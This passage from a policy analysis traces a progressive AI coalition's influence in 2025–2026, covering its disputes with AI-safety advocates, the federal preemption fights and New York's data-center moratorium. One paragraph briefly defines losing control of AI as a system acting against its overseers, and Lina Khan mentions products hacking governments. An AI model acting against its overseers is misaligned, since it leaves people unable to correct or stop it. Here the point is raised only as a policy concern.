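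Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement that takes on everybody's grievances, an "omnicause", could end up dropping the extreme risks it was created to address. It could also waste expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, which he considers the field's best assets. The Center for AI Safety ran into the second problem on a small scale when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

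In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a case where he thinks the wider agenda has already won. A draft federal bill combined real safety gains with preemption of many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the safety provisions. Leicht's complaint about the advertisements seems fair. But the group had already objected to the White House's treatment of state laws in July 2025, and some of those laws concern catastrophic risk, so it may have been following its own priorities rather than an ally's.

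Other safety advocates fear partisanship. One Transformer reader replied that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration, and that populist conservatives had their own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction. The declaration, whose supporters include Bannon and Beck, was partly a response to this problem. The coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan would worsen the problem, because its members come overwhelmingly from labor and progressive politics.

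Another reader disputed McCoy's diagnosis, arguing that losing control of AI, meaning that a system acts against the people overseeing it, is a different problem from a company having too much power or a worker losing a job. I think this is right, because breaking up a monopoly would not make any one model easier to shut down. But people who disagree about the diagnosis can still be allies if they want some of the same laws, such as liability for developers or independent oversight.

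Objections from the ethics side mostly concern who benefits from talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, likewise argues that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich.

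Timnit Gebru's view is the most directly relevant to the coalition because her Distributed AI Research Institute signed the statement. In an interview with Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture" and said existing laws could already hold them liable.

These arguments work better against chief executives than against PauseAI, which wants to stop what the executives are doing. The declaration also opposes regulatory capture and calls for developers to bear legal liability. The industry's spending also complicates Kayser-Bril's account. According to Transformer, a group of political committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists reported raising more than $75 million, and the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicize AI risks as "propaganda". At least part of the industry evidently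 sees such warnings as a threat. The worry about attention is harder to answer, because a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence may have little time left for hospital software or police surveillance.

Some on the left reject that choice. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the danger of catastrophe as one more reason not to let private companies decide the future, whether or not extinction is likely. That argument had a larger audience by September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the labs increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. It added that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before then. Safety advocates therefore probably need the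 coalition's supporters more than the coalition needs the supporters of AI safety.

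## Later campaigns and evidence of influence on policy

The coalition did very little under its own name after July 2025. It kept recruiting: it had more than 90 groups at launch, and the Civic Tech Field Guide put the number at more than 130 in March 2026. But there is no sign of a second statement, a joint letter or a lobbying campaign in that name. Members may have coordinated in private, which would leave little trace.

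The AI Now Institute's list of its own announcements supports the same conclusion. The statement appears there once, on launch day. Over the following eleven months, the institute listed as its own work Amba Kak's remarks to the UN General Assembly, testimony to Philadelphia's city council and to committees of both houses of Congress, and a panel on using policy to stop data-center expansion.

Other members campaigned separately. TechEquity, which works on technology and economic inequality, leads more than 40 labor, civil-rights and consumer groups pushing for AI laws in California. MediaJustice produced a report, *The People Say No*, and an organizing toolkit, which it promoted at a webinar described in May First's *Rewriting AI Narrative*. The coalition had always meant to leave policy to its members, but most of these groups would probably have run the same campaigns without it.

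### The People's AI Assembly

The closest event to a sequel was the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now held at Webster Hall in New York on 19 October 2026 with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization that is not on the statement's launch list. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) described a line around the block that included students carrying "no data center" signs, worried parents and some technology company employees. The evening opened with a video of technology executives, and the audience booed all of them, Elon Musk most loudly.

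When New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appeared in conversation with the actress Ilana Glazer, she asked whether he would push Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the state legislature had passed earlier in the year. He said "yes". Hochul had already paused new data centers by executive order, but only those using more than 50 megawatts of power, and only until the state finishes reviewing their environmental impact. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and make data centers above 5 megawatts meet renewable-energy and labor standards. A later governor could also undo an executive order more easily than a law.

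Mamdani complained that the national conversation treats AI as an arms race with China, so that "any of the humanistic concern gets pushed aside". Kak had predicted much the same in July 2025. *Our Risk, Their Reward* (MacFie, 2026) summarized a WIRED interview two weeks after that complaint, in which Mamdani expanded on data centers. He said the opposition to them gave him hope because it was bipartisan, noting that he and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, agreed on little else. He also said that companies disclose so little about their energy use that nobody can work out what AI costs society.

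Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, used her speech to attack AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate on slowing development and improving safety. She said the companies didn't need an exemption to stop their products from hacking governments. Naomi Klein also spoke. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), she described opposition to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power". Signing the data-center bill seems to have been the most specific demand of the night.

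The Assembly got more attention than the statement had. AI Now Institute's *Press* page lists coverage by TechCrunch, Gizmodo, C-SPAN, Democracy Now! and Coda Story, among others. It also lists a piece in *Blood in the Machine*, which isn't independent coverage, because the newsletter signed the statement and its writer, Brian Merchant, is AI Now's journalist in residence. AI Now's summaries of the coverage don't mention the People's AI Action Plan, and neither does the registration page, AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*. A speaker may have brought it up on stage, but AI Now would presumably have mentioned the plan in its publicity if it had wanted people to see the Assembly as the next step. The evidence connects the two by little more than a shared convener, a word in their names and a slogan about putting people first.

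### A test for influence

A policy decision is good evidence of the statement's influence if it meets three conditions:

- It came after the coalition published the statement on 22 July 2025.
- The person who made the decision, or a close observer, cites the statement or the coalition.
- Other causes do not explain the decision as well.

This test is strict because politicians rarely say where they got an idea. A legislator's aide could read the statement and use it without ever mentioning it. The coalition may therefore still have influenced a decision that fails only the second condition.

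Treating similar language alone as evidence of influence would be much too generous to the plan, as Mamdani's policy on schools illustrates. In September 2026 he announced a one-year ban on generative AI for students through eighth grade, which is close to the coalition's idea of letting communities refuse some AI technologies. He told WIRED that the ban would stop companies from using students as "guinea pigs", the same words the nurses' union president had used about patients in the launch release. But people have long used that phrase for the subjects of untested products, and according to Yildirim, Mamdani said at the Assembly that his team had taken inspiration from a similar ban in Norway.

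The Senate's rejection of the state-law moratorium fails the first condition because the vote took place three weeks before the statement. Individual coalition members did campaign against the moratorium before the vote, and Kak testified against it to a House committee in May. If either influenced the other, the vote influenced the statement, because it showed the coalition that the industry could lose in Congress.

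### Preemption after July 2025

The second attempt to block state AI laws is a fairer test of the statement's influence because it began four months after the statement. Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were again circulating preemption language. Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a federal standard, either separately or as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, Trump's adviser David Sacks led a last-minute push to get it into the defense bill.

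Opposition came quickly. State attorneys general wrote a letter of protest, and more than 270 state lawmakers echoed it, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language, citing inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had validated teenagers' impulses to self-harm. In a letter, House members objected to both the provision and a draft executive order with a similar purpose (Matsui, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

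Accounts of the defeat attributed it to causes other than the statement. According to The Daily Signal, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the proposal had lost momentum and lacked support. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited an alliance of child-safety groups, Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters, AI-safety advocates and leftists like Bernie Sanders. It also blamed Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz for opening with a proposal that had no meaningful federal standard. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, credited "a coalition of Republicans" in *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the provision, credited state lawmakers,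 parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

Some of this is people crediting their own side. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the split among them was probably essential, and a coalition of unions and progressive groups had little to do with it. MacKenzie's unions may well have included signatories. The closest match with the coalition's agenda is a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, which warned that the provision would endanger "our children, our workers, our grid, and our planet". It credited the earlier resistance to governors, attorneys general, state lawmakers and advocates "across the political spectrum", a much broader movement than the coalition.

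Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The signatories who had called the funding clause in the White House plan a revival of the moratorium had therefore judged the administration's intentions well.

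EPIC's role in this dispute is better documented than any other member's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers its responses over the year.

| Date | Event | EPIC's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws | The president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | The framework is "light on protection" |
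| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, based mainly on notices | It removes "many important safety and testing requirements" |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's | The commission has no authority to preempt state law |

EPIC's main argument is about the legal limits of executive power and does not depend on the People's AI Action Plan. The group also did not always win. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's original law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The administration may not need to win many cases if a lawsuit is enough to make a state change its law.

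Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the end of November 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their June draft, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, protections for minors, or rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

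Those exemptions suit the coalition better than AI-safety advocates. States could still regulate how hospitals and employers use AI, which is what most signatories care about, but laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models are most at risk. The exemptions could shrink if courts read "developer" broadly. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This would meet much of the signatories' objection to preemption, but American privacy law has long used such floors, so Trahan did not need to get the idea from the coalition.

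The bill's prospects depend on the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### New York's data-center moratorium

New York is the coalition's best case for having influenced policy, because the state's policy closely matches the statement's concerns about energy, air and water. Hochul's order made New York the first state to pause data-center construction, and both the order and the legislature's bill came after the statement.

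However, the evidence for a link is poor. The groups most visible in the campaign over Hochul's order are New York environmental and community organizations. *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (readMedia, 2026), the groups' announcement of a rally in Albany on 28 October, lists eleven organizations, including Frack Action, Food & Water Watch and a chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America. None of the eleven is on the statement's launch list, though some could have signed later.

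Public opinion is the simpler explanation for the moratorium. The organizers cited polls showing that New Yorkers overwhelmingly oppose AI data centers, and said that Hochul had acknowledged this. She was also up for election in November, so she had enough reason to act even without a national coalition's statement from the year before.

The organizers were unhappy with the state's review. Its plan covers whether the grid can handle data centers but leaves out electricity bills, air pollution, water use and noise, the harms that the coalition had named in its opening paragraph. The comment period, originally 30 days, was extended to the day after the election, and no hearings were scheduled.

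AI Now has a slightly better claim to influence than the statement does. It held its panel on stopping data-center expansion in December 2025, before the legislature passed the bill, but there is no evidence that anyone in Albany used its work. The Assembly came too late to affect the bill's passage or Hochul's order. It could still matter if Hochul signs the bill, since Mamdani endorsed her and works closely with her on childcare. Most of the credit would then belong to Mamdani and the bill's supporters, and some to the organizations that put him on stage.

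### Bracy's criticism and the politics of 2026

Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a member of the coalition, argued in *The Critics are Right* (2026) that progressives had done serious policy work on AI but hadn't achieved more because they failed to take it to the public or tie it to a political message that could "galvanize ordinary people". She thought that where they were gaining ground, it had a lot to do with how badly AI companies and their billionaires were behaving.

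Her explanation was partly that public campaigns are expensive and progressive groups have less money than groups on the right or AI-safety groups, though she gave no figures. But she didn't think money would fix the problem, because in her view the left's work "lacks soul". Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She also blamed the habit of dismissing AI as hype, since it is hard to build a movement around a technology you have called unimportant. The meeting in New Orleans that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration impressed her partly because she had never met 97% of the people there.

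Her essay describes TechEquity's California coalition and Demand Progress's federal campaigns but never mentions the People's AI Action Plan. The omission is telling because the plan, a joint message from more than 90 groups, looks like an attempt to do what she says the left failed to do. It avoids most of the jargon she complains about and refers to jobs, children and drinking water, but no public campaign followed it.

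The members' issues did gain ground during the year. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) reported that possible presidential candidates had taken up the subject, and argued that it could bring together rural and urban, Republican and Democratic communities. Bracy had wanted the left to learn from other movements, but the manager of Mamdani's general-election campaign told AI-safety advocates to learn from the left. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, a post on the forum LessWrong, themayadecline (2026) advised them to copy the populist left because its message and tactics were effective and "incredibly popular".

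Other evidence is less encouraging for progressives. In late September, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Wanted* (2026) was still calling for an organized movement against "AI oligarchs". Smith noted that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI policy.

The events of 2026 support Bracy more than they contradict her. She described people as "absolutely repelled" by the AI industry and said progressives should begin with the issues people meet in their own lives. Those issues, such as a data center nearby or a chatbot in a child's classroom, moved fastest that year. Naomi Klein's phrase "oligarch power" is closer to the abstract language Bracy wanted the left to get beyond. Hundreds of New Yorkers lined up to hear speakers like Klein, but a Manhattan audience that came to hear her probably needed little persuading.
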